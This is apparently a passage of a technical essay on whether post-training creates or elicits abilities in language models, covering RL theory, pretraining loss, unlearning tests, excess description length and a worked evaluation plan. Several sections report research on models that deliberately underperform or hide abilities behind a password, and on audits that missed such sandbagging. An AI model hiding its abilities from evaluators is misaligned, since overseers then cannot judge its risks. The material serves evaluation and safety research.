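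Outside string puzzles, the results are mixed. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with one complication at a time, such as a moving box or gravity. It then solved 60–70% of problems with unseen pairs of complications, up from almost none. On *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, models that had become good at two separate skills through RL did not reliably solve problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because two pieces of a simulation can be joined, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect its parts. In both studies, models solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

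Depth is only one form of difficulty. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* distinguishes longer chains from switching between skills and from steps that depend on much earlier results. A model that can apply one function eight times may still fail when it has to alternate between two. The coding team should therefore pair different kinds of bugs in its test, including pairs where the second repair depends on the first.

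### What a model can reach within a budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define the difference these experiments are about. They ask whether the base model could produce a solution in practice, with a limited amount of sampling and search, because language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, which makes almost any solution possible in principle. The behaviours the model can reach within those limits are its accessible support. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes other behaviours reachable is creation.

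They distinguish four situations:

| Where the behaviour lies | What the base model does | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary outputs | Usually succeeds | Make success steadier |
| In the tail | Succeeds rarely, but within a feasible number of attempts | Make rare successes common |
| Behind a barrier | Loses its way at an intermediate step | Change how it produces attempts, for example by search, tools or rewards for useful steps |
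| Outside its support | Never gets there | Supply new information or use a different model |

Partial credit probably helped the model get past a barrier to solving the HAS puzzles. On this account, the name of the training method isn't enough to tell whether training created an ability or brought it out. RL may only make existing successes more common, and supervised training can create an ability if its examples come from a stronger model or a search.

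The mathematics shows why large gains can still be elicitation. A common form of RL maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the best possible result of such training satisfies

new odds of success = old odds × e^(1/β).

Raising the success rate from 20% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by about 9. Raising it from one in a million to one in two multiplies them by about a million, which requires a β of about 0.07. The same formula covers both cases in principle, but a run has to sample a success before it can reinforce it. With 768 attempts per step, a behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt appears about eight times per step, while one with a one-in-a-million chance appears about once every 1,300 steps.

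Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no single correct measurement. The result depends on the prompt, the sampling method, the grader and the budget, so the same training run can count as creation with a budget of 100 attempts and as elicitation with a budget of ten million. Measuring how much information the training supplied would avoid a fixed cut-off, but it requires further training runs.

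#### From one in a million to one in two

An increase in success rate from one in a million to one in two isn't enough to show whether a model has acquired an ability. For example, a model that guesses the six-digit codes of various safes is right about once in a million attempts. If training then teaches it half of the codes, it is right half the time. It has plainly acquired knowledge, even though before training it would have had a 95% chance of opening any given safe within three million random guesses.

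A second model can repair a certain kind of bug whenever it tries, but it almost always writes an essay about the bug instead. It attempts a repair once in a million responses, and training raises this to one in two. The success rates match those of the first model, but here training only changed how often the model used a skill. A good prompt would distinguish the two cases. Telling the second model to start its answer with a program should bring out the repairs, while no instruction would help the first model guess the codes. Harding and Sharadin define a capability by how often a model succeeds when it tries, which supports the same conclusions, though they might doubt that a one-in-a-million action is practically available to the second model.

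The purpose of the claim also matters. Where the skill came from makes no difference to a customer buying a tool that gets one attempt per bug, so the seller can fairly say that the model gained the ability, in the sense that the product couldn't do the job before and now can.

For a safety team deciding whether to release the *base* model, whether an attacker can get the ability cheaply matters more than whether its later appearance is called elicitation. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 0.01% chance of success. With three million attempts and an automatic way to recognise success, the chance is 95%. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that takes 30 billion tokens, or $30,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A rich attacker might pay that. An attacker might also find a prompt that raises the success rate a thousandfold, which would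 cut the cost to $30.

To judge what RL can do, a researcher needs to know how the first successes arose. RL amplified an existing ability if the model produced those successes unaided and RL then made them common. If they appeared only after partial credit or easier puzzles had changed what the model tried, the training procedure contributed something that no practical amount of extra sampling would have supplied.

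#### Sorting the coding model's gains

The coding team can apply this bug by bug. It takes the bugs that the trained model now solves at least half the time, and gives the base model 256 attempts at each with its best prompt. Suppose there are 140 such bugs:

| Base model's successes in 256 attempts (invented numbers) | Bugs | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 90 | Made an existing skill more reliable |
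| 1 to 25 | 38 | Made rare successes common |
| None | 12 | May have created an ability |

The 12 bugs need more testing because a bug that the base model solves 1% of the time has an 8% chance of going unsolved in all 256 attempts. Zero successes in 256 attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 1.2%. The team should therefore take several thousand new samples for these bugs, allow longer answers and add solved examples of similar bugs to the prompt. It should also read the successful repairs in the middle row, since some may have passed weak tests by accident. If the base model still fails on ten of the 12, the team can claim that training made those ten solvable at that sampling budget, which is a much narrower but better supported claim than the 50-point gain suggests.

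### The exchange over pretraining loss

The question reached a wider audience in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure for limits on AI development. In his post for OpenAI, he describes a simplified view in which developers pretrain a model on a large computer, then use prompting, fine-tuning or RL to elicit its latent capabilities. If pretraining determines which capabilities can be elicited, it makes sense to track how well it went. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by pretraining loss and agree on levels they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor their models.

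The loss is the average of −log P over a held-out text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at each position. A lower loss means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

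Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that RL can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. According to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
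| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that its scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

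These figures are a serious objection to using loss as the only limit. GPT-4.5 would have reached a limit of 0.88, but the more capable o3 would not. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in those years came from later training and reasoning, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Pachocki had already acknowledged in his post that the measure has a weakness, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing the loss.

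Kaplan's figures show that what happens after pretraining changes a model's benchmark scores. They can't show whether it creates abilities or brings out existing ones, because both would produce the same figures. If GPT-4o's base model could solve o3's problems once in 500 attempts, RL could have raised the score by making those solutions common. If it could never solve them, RL could have raised the score just as much by teaching it something new. The pretraining loss would be about 0.904 in either case, since it describes the model before RL.

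Two models with equal losses may have started with different abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a skill, and having it lowers the loss on that token from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by about 0.00005, too little to show up in the third decimal place.

Pachocki's view could also hold despite the comparison with GPT-4.5. A lower loss might give a model more potential, and OpenAI may have developed o3's potential further than GPT-4.5's. Giving both base models the same RL would test this. If GPT-4.5's base model then performed better, that would support the idea that pretraining determines how far later training can go, but it wouldn't show whether the trained abilities were already present before RL.

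To determine this, OpenAI would have to test the base model behind o3 on problems that o3 solves reliably. It would use the prompt that works best for the base model and allow it as many total tokens as o3 uses, then many thousands more attempts, checking the reasoning as well as the answers. For problems that the base model solved within the first budget, RL would have added little except convenience. Problems that it solved only after thousands of attempts would show how much rarer the ability was before RL, and problems that it never solved would be the best candidates for abilities that training added.

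## Using a short training run as the test

An ability can fail to show up even in several thousand attempts. A model that can repair bugs but writes essays about them instead would score close to zero until somebody found the right instruction. A model might also underperform deliberately during an RL run, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean it lacks the ability. Evaluators therefore sometimes fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on the task and then test it again.

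Like a relearning test, a short training run is hard to interpret because it gives the model practice at the skill being tested. Suppose the coding team's base model repairs 4% of bugs in COBOL, an old programming language for business software, and 52% after training on 20 worked repairs. It may have been able to repair COBOL bugs all along, or it may have learnt how from the 20 examples.

A prompt can also supply the ability it is meant to test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues accept asking a model to imitate a professional translator as a reasonable way to test whether it can translate French words. They don't accept a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies that ability. Twenty worked repairs in a prompt could either draw out an ability the model already has or supply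 one it lacks.

### Abilities locked behind a password

To check whether short training brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models that certainly have them. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a strong model on good answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting "password-locked" model does well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to restore its performance without using the password, and used its score with the password to measure how much there was to restore.

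"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studied models trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The hidden abilities were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Putting solved examples in the prompt, without any training, didn't help.

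Training on one branch of mathematics also restored the model's ability in the others, and training on one subject usually restored much of its ability in the rest, even when each subject had its own password. Training on examples from a task that the researchers had never locked was much less effective.

Short training failed or fell short in several cases:

- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, left the locked model better than Llama 7B but often far below its score with the password, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which could underestimate it for the same reason.
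- On explanations of faults in code, good reference answers never brought the model up to its password score. Answers from the strong model that it had learnt to imitate did, so the style of the demonstrations matters as well as their quality.
- RL often worked without any demonstrations, but only if the model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It did poorly in mathematics when the model was imitating one that hardly ever solved a problem.

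Fine-tuning may remove a lock unusually easily when the lock was itself added by fine-tuning. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models locked this way with small models locked from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but that was still a small number.

Later experiments mostly agree that a few good examples can restore a model's hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) as a case in which they restored locked abilities, and reports a similar result of its own. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to find those two. In both, a single correct demonstration of a test restored full performance on it.

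Training on a different test was less dependable. One of the two models, Cedar, underperformed broadly, and training it on one science question brought it to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Training it on other tasks didn't improve its hacking, and the second team classified it as harmless. A safety team that trains a model on harmless tasks to bring out a dangerous ability could make the same mistake.

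Even with short training runs, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, because some of the honest models also improved. Oak itself gained 7% from one example of a reasoning task on which it wasn't hiding any ability. A gain therefore doesn't show that a model was hiding an ability.

Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method Hofstätter and colleagues had found effective. This didn't improve test performance and often lowered it. Taylor and colleagues think the earlier success may have come from training data that were closer to the tests. Such data make recovery more likely, but also make the examples more likely to teach the skill.

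Researchers still use password locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version in which training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is absent, on the assumption that this makes the lock harder to undo. But an ordinary model has no password that would show how much ability it had before the short run, so evaluators need another way to tell whether the run recovered an ability or taught it.

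### Training on some facts and testing on others

One way is to test the model on things the training examples couldn't have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024) did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to evaluate unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

One unlearning experiment used sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events in the 20th century. After unlearning was applied to all of them, the facts were split at random into a larger part, T, with 628 facts, and a smaller part, V, with 157. The model was then retrained on T and tested on V. Learning the facts in T doesn't help the model guess those in V, so if accuracy on V recovers, the model must have kept the facts in V despite the unlearning.

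Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

Both models get the same practice with the question format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested.

The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That score keeps 81% of the original model's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

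Deeb and Roger checked their assumption with a control. They invented people with random years of birth, took a model that had never seen any of them, and retrained it on some of the birthdays. Its best score on the others was 31.2%. That is 6 points above guessing, but luck could account for the difference, since the standard error on 157 questions is 3.5 points and they report the best result from several learning rates and epochs.

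The results were different when a model first learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then underwent unlearning. One method still had a high recovery rate, but the other two had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to what a model that remembered none of them would get by guessing.

This could have been a failure of the test, but another experiment makes that less likely. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of the birthdays. The withheld birthdays had to still be present in the first half. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts that a model learnt in fine-tuning, so the two unlearning methods probably did remove many of the birthdays. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier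 to erase than knowledge from pretraining, though the evidence comes from one artificial dataset.

Failure to recover V still doesn't prove that the facts are gone. A model could hide each fact separately, in which case retraining on T would uncover only T. The learning rate could also be wrong. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively over learning rates and training lengths to recover accuracy after one method designed to make fine-tuning difficult. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and only intervene while the model is running. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, warns that these methods may suppress an answer and leave the underlying representation intact.

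The main limitation for the coding team is that the design needs independent facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability the design doesn't cover, because practice on some programming tasks helps with others. If training on 20 worked repairs improves the model's score on 200 new bugs, the repairs may have taught it a method that also works on the new bugs.

### The same training for a control

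For a skill, the team can give the same short training to a model that certainly lacks it. In the COBOL case, an ideal control would be a model built in the same way from the same pretraining text, minus everything about COBOL. Both models train on the same 20 repairs and take the same test of 200 new bugs:

| Model (invented numbers) | Before | After 20 repairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 4% | 52% | 48 points |
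| Control without COBOL | 3% | 15% | 12 points |

The control gained 12 points from the examples, so the model under test could have gained about as much from them. The other 36 points of its gain are evidence that it already knew some COBOL. The standard error of this 36-point difference is about 4.5 points if few bugs went from solved to unsolved. If the control had reached 45%, it would have gained 42 points, and the remaining 6-point difference would have been little more than one standard error.

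The choice of the 20 repairs adds more noise, since some sets of examples will be more instructive than others. If the gain varies between sets with a standard deviation of 8 points, this variation alone gives the difference between the models a standard error of 11 points when each model trains on one set of its own, and 5 points when each trains on five. Training both models on the same sets should reduce the standard error further, because a good set will probably help both.

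The result is misleading if the control is worse at learning in general. A much smaller model might gain only 12 points because it learns little from 20 examples of anything. The team can check this by inventing a new programming language and training both models on 20 repairs in it. If the model under test gains 40 points in that language and the control gains 5, the 36-point difference on COBOL is not evidence that the model already knew COBOL.

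Few teams can afford to pretrain a model without COBOL for comparison. It is cheaper to give the same model the invented language as a control task. If the model gains 48 points from 20 repairs in COBOL but only 12 from 20 repairs in the invented language, it probably already knew something about COBOL. This comparison requires the two languages to be about equally hard to learn, which is difficult to establish. For example, an invented language that looks a lot like Python would be easy for any model that knows Python.

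### How many examples it takes

A single training length can hide the difference between the two models. The team can learn more by training separate copies on different numbers of repairs:

| Worked repairs (invented numbers) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 4% | 41% | 49% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| Control without COBOL | 3% | 4% | 7% | 15% | 34% | 53% |

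After training on 500 repairs, the model under test and the control score nearly the same, so a team that tested only at that point would conclude that the model under test had no advantage. But a single repair brings out most of what that model can do, and hundreds more add little, while the control keeps improving as it trains on more repairs.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that 512 demonstrations were hardly better than four for programming, mathematics and explaining faults. But MMLU took hundreds of examples, even though the model certainly had the ability already. They suggest that a one-letter answer provides less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. A slow rise in performance is therefore weak evidence that the training taught something new, at least when the answers are short.

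### Excess description length

Counting examples treats a letter and a page of code as equal. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits of information instead. Excess description length (EDL) is meant to measure how much of the information in the training answers a model has absorbed in a form that helps it with new examples. An evaluator calculates it as follows:

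1. Before the model trains on an example, record −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and an answer with a probability of 1/16 costs 4.
2. Train on that example, then do the same with the next one until the model has seen all n examples once. The sum of the costs is the description length.
3. Complete the training, including any further passes over the data, and measure the average cost L of an answer on held-out examples.
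4. Subtract n × L from the sum.

If ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, then

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Donoway and colleagues explain the first term with two people who start with identical models and the same questions. Alice also has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. After each answer, both update their models in the same way. The description length is the number of bits Alice has to send before Bob has her trained model. The subtraction removes the part of each answer that even the trained model can't predict.

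A model with a latent ability should need few bits of information from the training data, because the data only has to specify which of the model's abilities to use. For example, a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of reply is wanted. Picking one of eight equally likely kinds takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model without the ability has to learn the content of that ability from the training data. Learning a hundred unrelated facts, each with 16 equally likely values, takes 100 × log₂ 16 = 400 bits.

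#### A small example

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer. The first has a latent ability, and its loss on new examples falls to 1 bit after one training example and to 0.5 after two, then stays there. The second has to learn the skill, and its loss falls by 0.1 bits with each training example until it also reaches 0.5, after 35 examples.

| Examples | Latent ability: final cost | EDL | EDL per example | New skill: final cost | EDL | EDL per example |
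|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| 35 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 63 | 1.8 |

The first model's losses on the eight examples add up to 4 + 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 8 bits. Subtracting the final loss of 0.5 bits for each example leaves 4 bits. The second model needed 63 bits, about 16 times as much, to reach the same final loss.

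After eight examples, however, the two models have almost the same EDL, even though one has finished learning and the other has barely started. A low EDL is a sign of latent ability only if performance has improved a great deal, because a model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero.

The trend in EDL per example is also informative, since it falls steadily for the latent ability and rises for the new skill. Donoway and colleagues expect such a rise when a model has to see several separate things before it can do the task. If there are 20 equally common kinds of COBOL bug, a model needs an average of about 72 random examples to see each kind at least once. After that, further examples add little and EDL per example falls again.

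#### What the theory proves

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or more on average, provided that no update makes the model worse on average on new examples. They also show that EDL should be about zero when the training answers are random, though it can be negative if the model memorises those answers and becomes overconfident on new examples. With unlimited data and training that finds the best possible model, EDL per example converges to an older measure that uses the lowest achievable loss in place of L.

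These results don't prove that a low EDL means a model already had the ability before training. The evidence for that link comes from experiments and simplified examples like the one above. EDL also depends on the learning rate and the rest of the training procedure, so EDL values are comparable only when these are the same. The theory covers SFT but not RL.

Format can distort this measurement, as it distorts ordinary scores. A model that has to begin every answer with "The answer is" learns the phrase from a few examples, and the early drop in loss can look like training has elicited a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend computing the loss only on the tokens of the answer itself.

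#### Measurements of bits and parameters

Donoway and colleagues summarise results from a companion study of Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. When the researchers shuffled the training answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily if the model already had the ability, but rose at first if the ability was new.

In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers deliberately taught models a prior skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured how the models learnt a related task. The learning pattern changed from that of a new ability to that of a latent one, and the measured information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the reverse of the control design, since the researchers know exactly what they added.

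*Bits That Count*, apparently that companion study, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks ranged from arithmetic to reading comprehension and science questions.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the number of parameters that training can change, rather than the amount of data. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

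The first figure, 100 parameters, is strong evidence of prior ability. At 16 bits each, they can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a new skill. The second figure, 10,000 parameters, is weaker evidence because they could hold 20 kilobytes, enough for a fair number of rules or facts, or a short description of a new procedure.

### Does fast learning prove prior knowledge?

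Even if a latent ability makes learning fast, a model that learns fast did not necessarily have a latent ability. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, provide figures for checking how well fast learning indicates one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their code numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was correct.

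That threshold is low, but guessing would rarely meet it. If the model picked at random from the full list of 18,961 codes, about two of the 800 terms would pass.

| Before training | Average time to learn | Learnt after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 50 | 2.9 epochs | 98.4% |
| No correct answer in 50 | 11.4 epochs | 69.7% |

Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning speed after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. Facts that the model got right in at least 10% of samples took an average of 1.0 epochs to learn, compared with 3.4 for the other latent facts.

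So prior knowledge predicts fast learning, but fast learning is much weaker evidence of prior knowledge, because few facts were latent. The model learnt 71.9% of all the facts, which implies that only about 60 of the 800 were in the latent group. About nine out of ten facts that it learnt therefore came from the other group. It learnt about 72 new facts from that group in the fourth epoch, the group's fastest, but never more than about 13 per epoch from the latent group. Some facts in the larger group may also have been latent, since a fact that the model had a 0.5% chance of answering correctly would yield no correct answers in 50 samples 78% of the time.

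Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested the model on a second list of terms that it hadn't trained on. Of the 379 it got wrong at first, 5.8%, or about 22, became correct at some point while it trained on other terms. This happened more often for latent facts. Since the codes can't be worked out from one another, getting an untrained term right is better evidence of prior knowledge than fast learning is. But they counted any fact that was correct at even one of 20 checkpoints, so some may be borderline answers that flipped by chance.

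A model can also learn a skill quickly because it already has related ones. A Spanish speaker will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, even if neither knows any Italian at the start. A base model that has never seen COBOL might learn it quickly because it knows how other languages handle loops and files. EDL would be low relative to the improvement whether the model already had the skill or only most of its parts, since either way it needs little further information.

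The COBOL team could distinguish prior knowledge from fast learning by borrowing from the design for facts. It would train the model on repairs that involve only some of the language's statements, then test it on bugs that depend on other statements whose behaviour nobody could guess from the examples or from other languages. If the model repairs those too, it must have known some COBOL before the training. If it improves only on bugs that involve the practised statements, it probably just learned quickly.

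## A test plan for a training run, worked through with numbers

A team has to plan most of these tests before training starts, because it can't add some of them afterwards. For example, if the model trains on every bug the team has, none are left for a held-out test.

This case is invented, including every score, count and price. The coding team trains a new model by RL for 400 updates of 512 attempts each, or 204,800 attempts in total. Another team will then give the model one round of instruction tuning.

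### Before the run

The team first writes down its claim that, at handoff, the model will repair at least 40% of new bugs on the first attempt in both the training harness, A, and a second harness, B, that the team doesn't use for training. The team also claims that the model will still repair at least 40% in A after instruction tuning. The bugs are in Python programs of up to 300 lines, from projects absent from the training data, and the model may use up to 20,000 tokens per attempt.

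A score of exactly 40% wouldn't establish this claim, since a slightly worse model would reach it nearly half the time. If the true rate is 40%, the number of repairs on 300 bugs averages 120, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 8.5. It is 135 or more only about 4% of the time, and 105 or fewer about as often. So the team writes into the plan that 135 or more repairs (45%) will establish the claim, 105 or fewer (35%) will refute it, and anything in between will leave it unproven.

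The team next writes 550 new bugs as test items and keeps them all out of training. It will use 50 to find a good prompt for the base model, 200 to monitor the run, and 300 for the final scores. Nobody may use results on those 300 to choose a prompt, a checkpoint or a training method.

With the best of ten prompts, the base model repairs 20% of the final bugs and 20% of a sample of 300 training bugs, so the two sets are about equally hard for it.

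### What each test costs

| Stage | Test | Attempts | Order of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Ten prompts for the base model, 50 bugs | 500 | Keep |
| Before | Base model on 300 practised and 300 final bugs | 600 | Keep |
| During | Ten checkpoints on 200 bugs, four attempts at each | 8,000 | 2nd |
| During | Second grader on the same attempts | None | Keep |
| During | Format-trained control, 50 updates | 25,600 | 3rd |
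| Handoff | Trained model on practised and final bugs, control on final bugs | 900 | Keep |
| Handoff | Trained and base models in harness B | 600 | 5th |
| Handoff | Base model, 256 attempts at each of 40 bugs | 10,240 | 1st |
| After tuning | Trained model and control on final bugs | 600 | Keep |
| After five more updates | Trained model and control on final bugs | 600 | 4th |

The tests and the control together use 47,640 attempts, or 23% of what the run uses. If the team has to cut some, it can start with the base model's 256 attempts per bug, because only a claim that training *created* the ability depends on them. It can then cut most of the testing during the run. If it decides in advance to keep the last checkpoint, testing three checkpoints with one attempt per bug is enough, which takes 600 attempts instead of 8,000.

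The control takes a lot of extra work because the team has to train it. Fifty updates are enough if the control then produces readable repairs about as often as the trained model. A team without the resources to train a control can at least count the readable repairs from the base model and the trained model. After those three cuts, about 4,000 attempts remain, or 2% of the run.

The relearning test comes fourth for a product team, but a safety team should cut it last. A team can drop harness B if every customer will use harness A. It can drop the retention test only if nobody will train the model further. That test also needs two rounds of instruction tuning, one for the trained model and one for the control.

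At $1 per million tokens, an attempt costs 2 cents and the full schedule less than $1,000. Writing a bug with two independent sets of tests might take an hour, so the new bugs would take 550 hours. The cuts therefore save very little money here, and it will be tempting to write fewer bugs instead. Using 150 final bugs rather than 300 would widen a 95% interval from ±5.6 points to ±8. The order of cuts matters more for long agent tasks, because at 5 million tokens per attempt the same schedule would cost about $240,000.

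The coding team makes only the first cut.

### During the run

The team tests ten checkpoints on the same 200 bugs, always in harness A and with the same prompt and limits. Suppose the variance of the paired difference between two checkpoints is 0.22 per bug, of which 0.20 is answer noise. With one attempt per bug, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22/200), or 3.3 points. Four attempts per bug reduce the answer noise to 0.05 and the standard error to √(0.07/200), or 1.9 points. The team can then distinguish a 4-point change between checkpoints from luck, which it could not do with one attempt.

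A second grader marks the same repairs with tests that the RL run never used. If the gap between the two graders grows by more than 5 points, training pauses until somebody has read the disputed repairs. In this example the gap stays small. At the end, repairs for 210 of the 300 practised bugs pass the training tests, and 204 of those repairs also pass the second grader's tests.

These scores guide the run and pick the checkpoint, but the team doesn't report them as the model's success rate.

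### At handoff and afterwards

The later stage is one pass of instruction tuning over 8,000 everyday instructions, at the learning rate the next team intends to use. For the relearning test, the coding team then trains the model on 160 correct repairs of practised bugs, saved from the RL run, in five updates of 32 examples each. The control goes through the same instruction tuning and the same five updates.

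Each row of the table covers 300 bugs, with one attempt per bug. The last column is the second score minus the first, with a 95% interval from the paired formula. The second grader gave all the scores on final bugs.

| First and second score | Scores | Solved only in the first | Solved only in the second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised bugs: base model, trained model | 20%, 70% | 5 | 155 | +50 (44 to 56) |
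| Final bugs: base model, trained model | 20%, 55% | 10 | 115 | +35 (29 to 41) |
| Final bugs: control, trained model | 35%, 55% | 13 | 73 | +20 (14 to 26) |
| Trained model: harness A, harness B | 55%, 45% | 53 | 23 | −10 (−16 to −4) |
| Trained model: handoff, after tuning | 55%, 30% | 83 | 8 | −25 (−31 to −19) |
| Trained model: after tuning, after five updates | 30%, 54% | 10 | 82 | +24 (18 to 30) |
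| After five updates: control, trained model | 35%, 54% | 15 | 72 | +19 (13 to 25) |

After the first row, the team can claim that the final checkpoint passes more often than the base model on practised bugs, and that the difference isn't due to chance. It can't yet claim anything about other bugs.

The next two rows show the results on new bugs. The trained model gained 35 points, so 15 of the 50 points it gained on practised bugs didn't transfer. The control gained 15 points from practice with the format. It produced readable repairs for 280 bugs, and 105 of them (37.5%) worked. The base model had the same success rate on its readable repairs, 60 out of 160. So the control got better at producing repairs that the software could apply, but not at repairing programs. The trained model produced 285 readable repairs, and 165 of them (58%) worked. The team can now claim that training made the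 model better at repairing new bugs in harness A, by about 20 points more than format practice explains.

In harness B the model made 135 repairs, the number the plan required. The base model scored 20% there too, so a good part of the gain remains after the change of harness. The team can't tell whether the missing 10 points come from the model's habits or from a flaw in B without the crossed design, which would require training a second copy of the model in B.

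The result in B is also the most fragile in the table. The calculation treats the bugs as independent. If they came from 30 projects with ten bugs each, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, the 300 bugs would provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones (300/1.9). The model would then need 140 repairs instead of 135, and the claim for harness B would be unproven.

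Instruction tuning lowers the score in A to 90 repairs, below the 105 that refute the claim. The model still produces a readable repair for 280 bugs, so the low score isn't simply due to missing or unreadable answers. The control falls too, but only from 35% to 30%. The trained model no longer has any advantage over the control, and someone who tested only the instruction-tuned versions would conclude that the RL run had taught nothing beyond the format.

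The control and the trained model start from the same score, but the five updates raise the control by 5 points and the trained model by 24. If the trained model had kept nothing from the RL run, it should have gained about as much as the control. The team can therefore claim that instruction tuning suppressed the skill without erasing it.

The team still can't claim that the skill is new. Supporting that claim would have required the 256 attempts per bug that the team cut, and even 256 failures wouldn't prove that a bug was beyond the base model's ability.

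The finding, in two sentences:

At handoff, the model repaired 55% of new bugs in its training harness (95% interval 49–61%), 20 points more than a format-trained control (14–26 points). In a second harness, it repaired 45% (39–51%). Instruction tuning reduced the 55% to 30% (25–35%), which refutes the claim that the skill lasts. Five updates then raised the model's repair rate to 54% (48–60%) but the control's only to 35%, so instruction tuning had suppressed the skill, not erased it.

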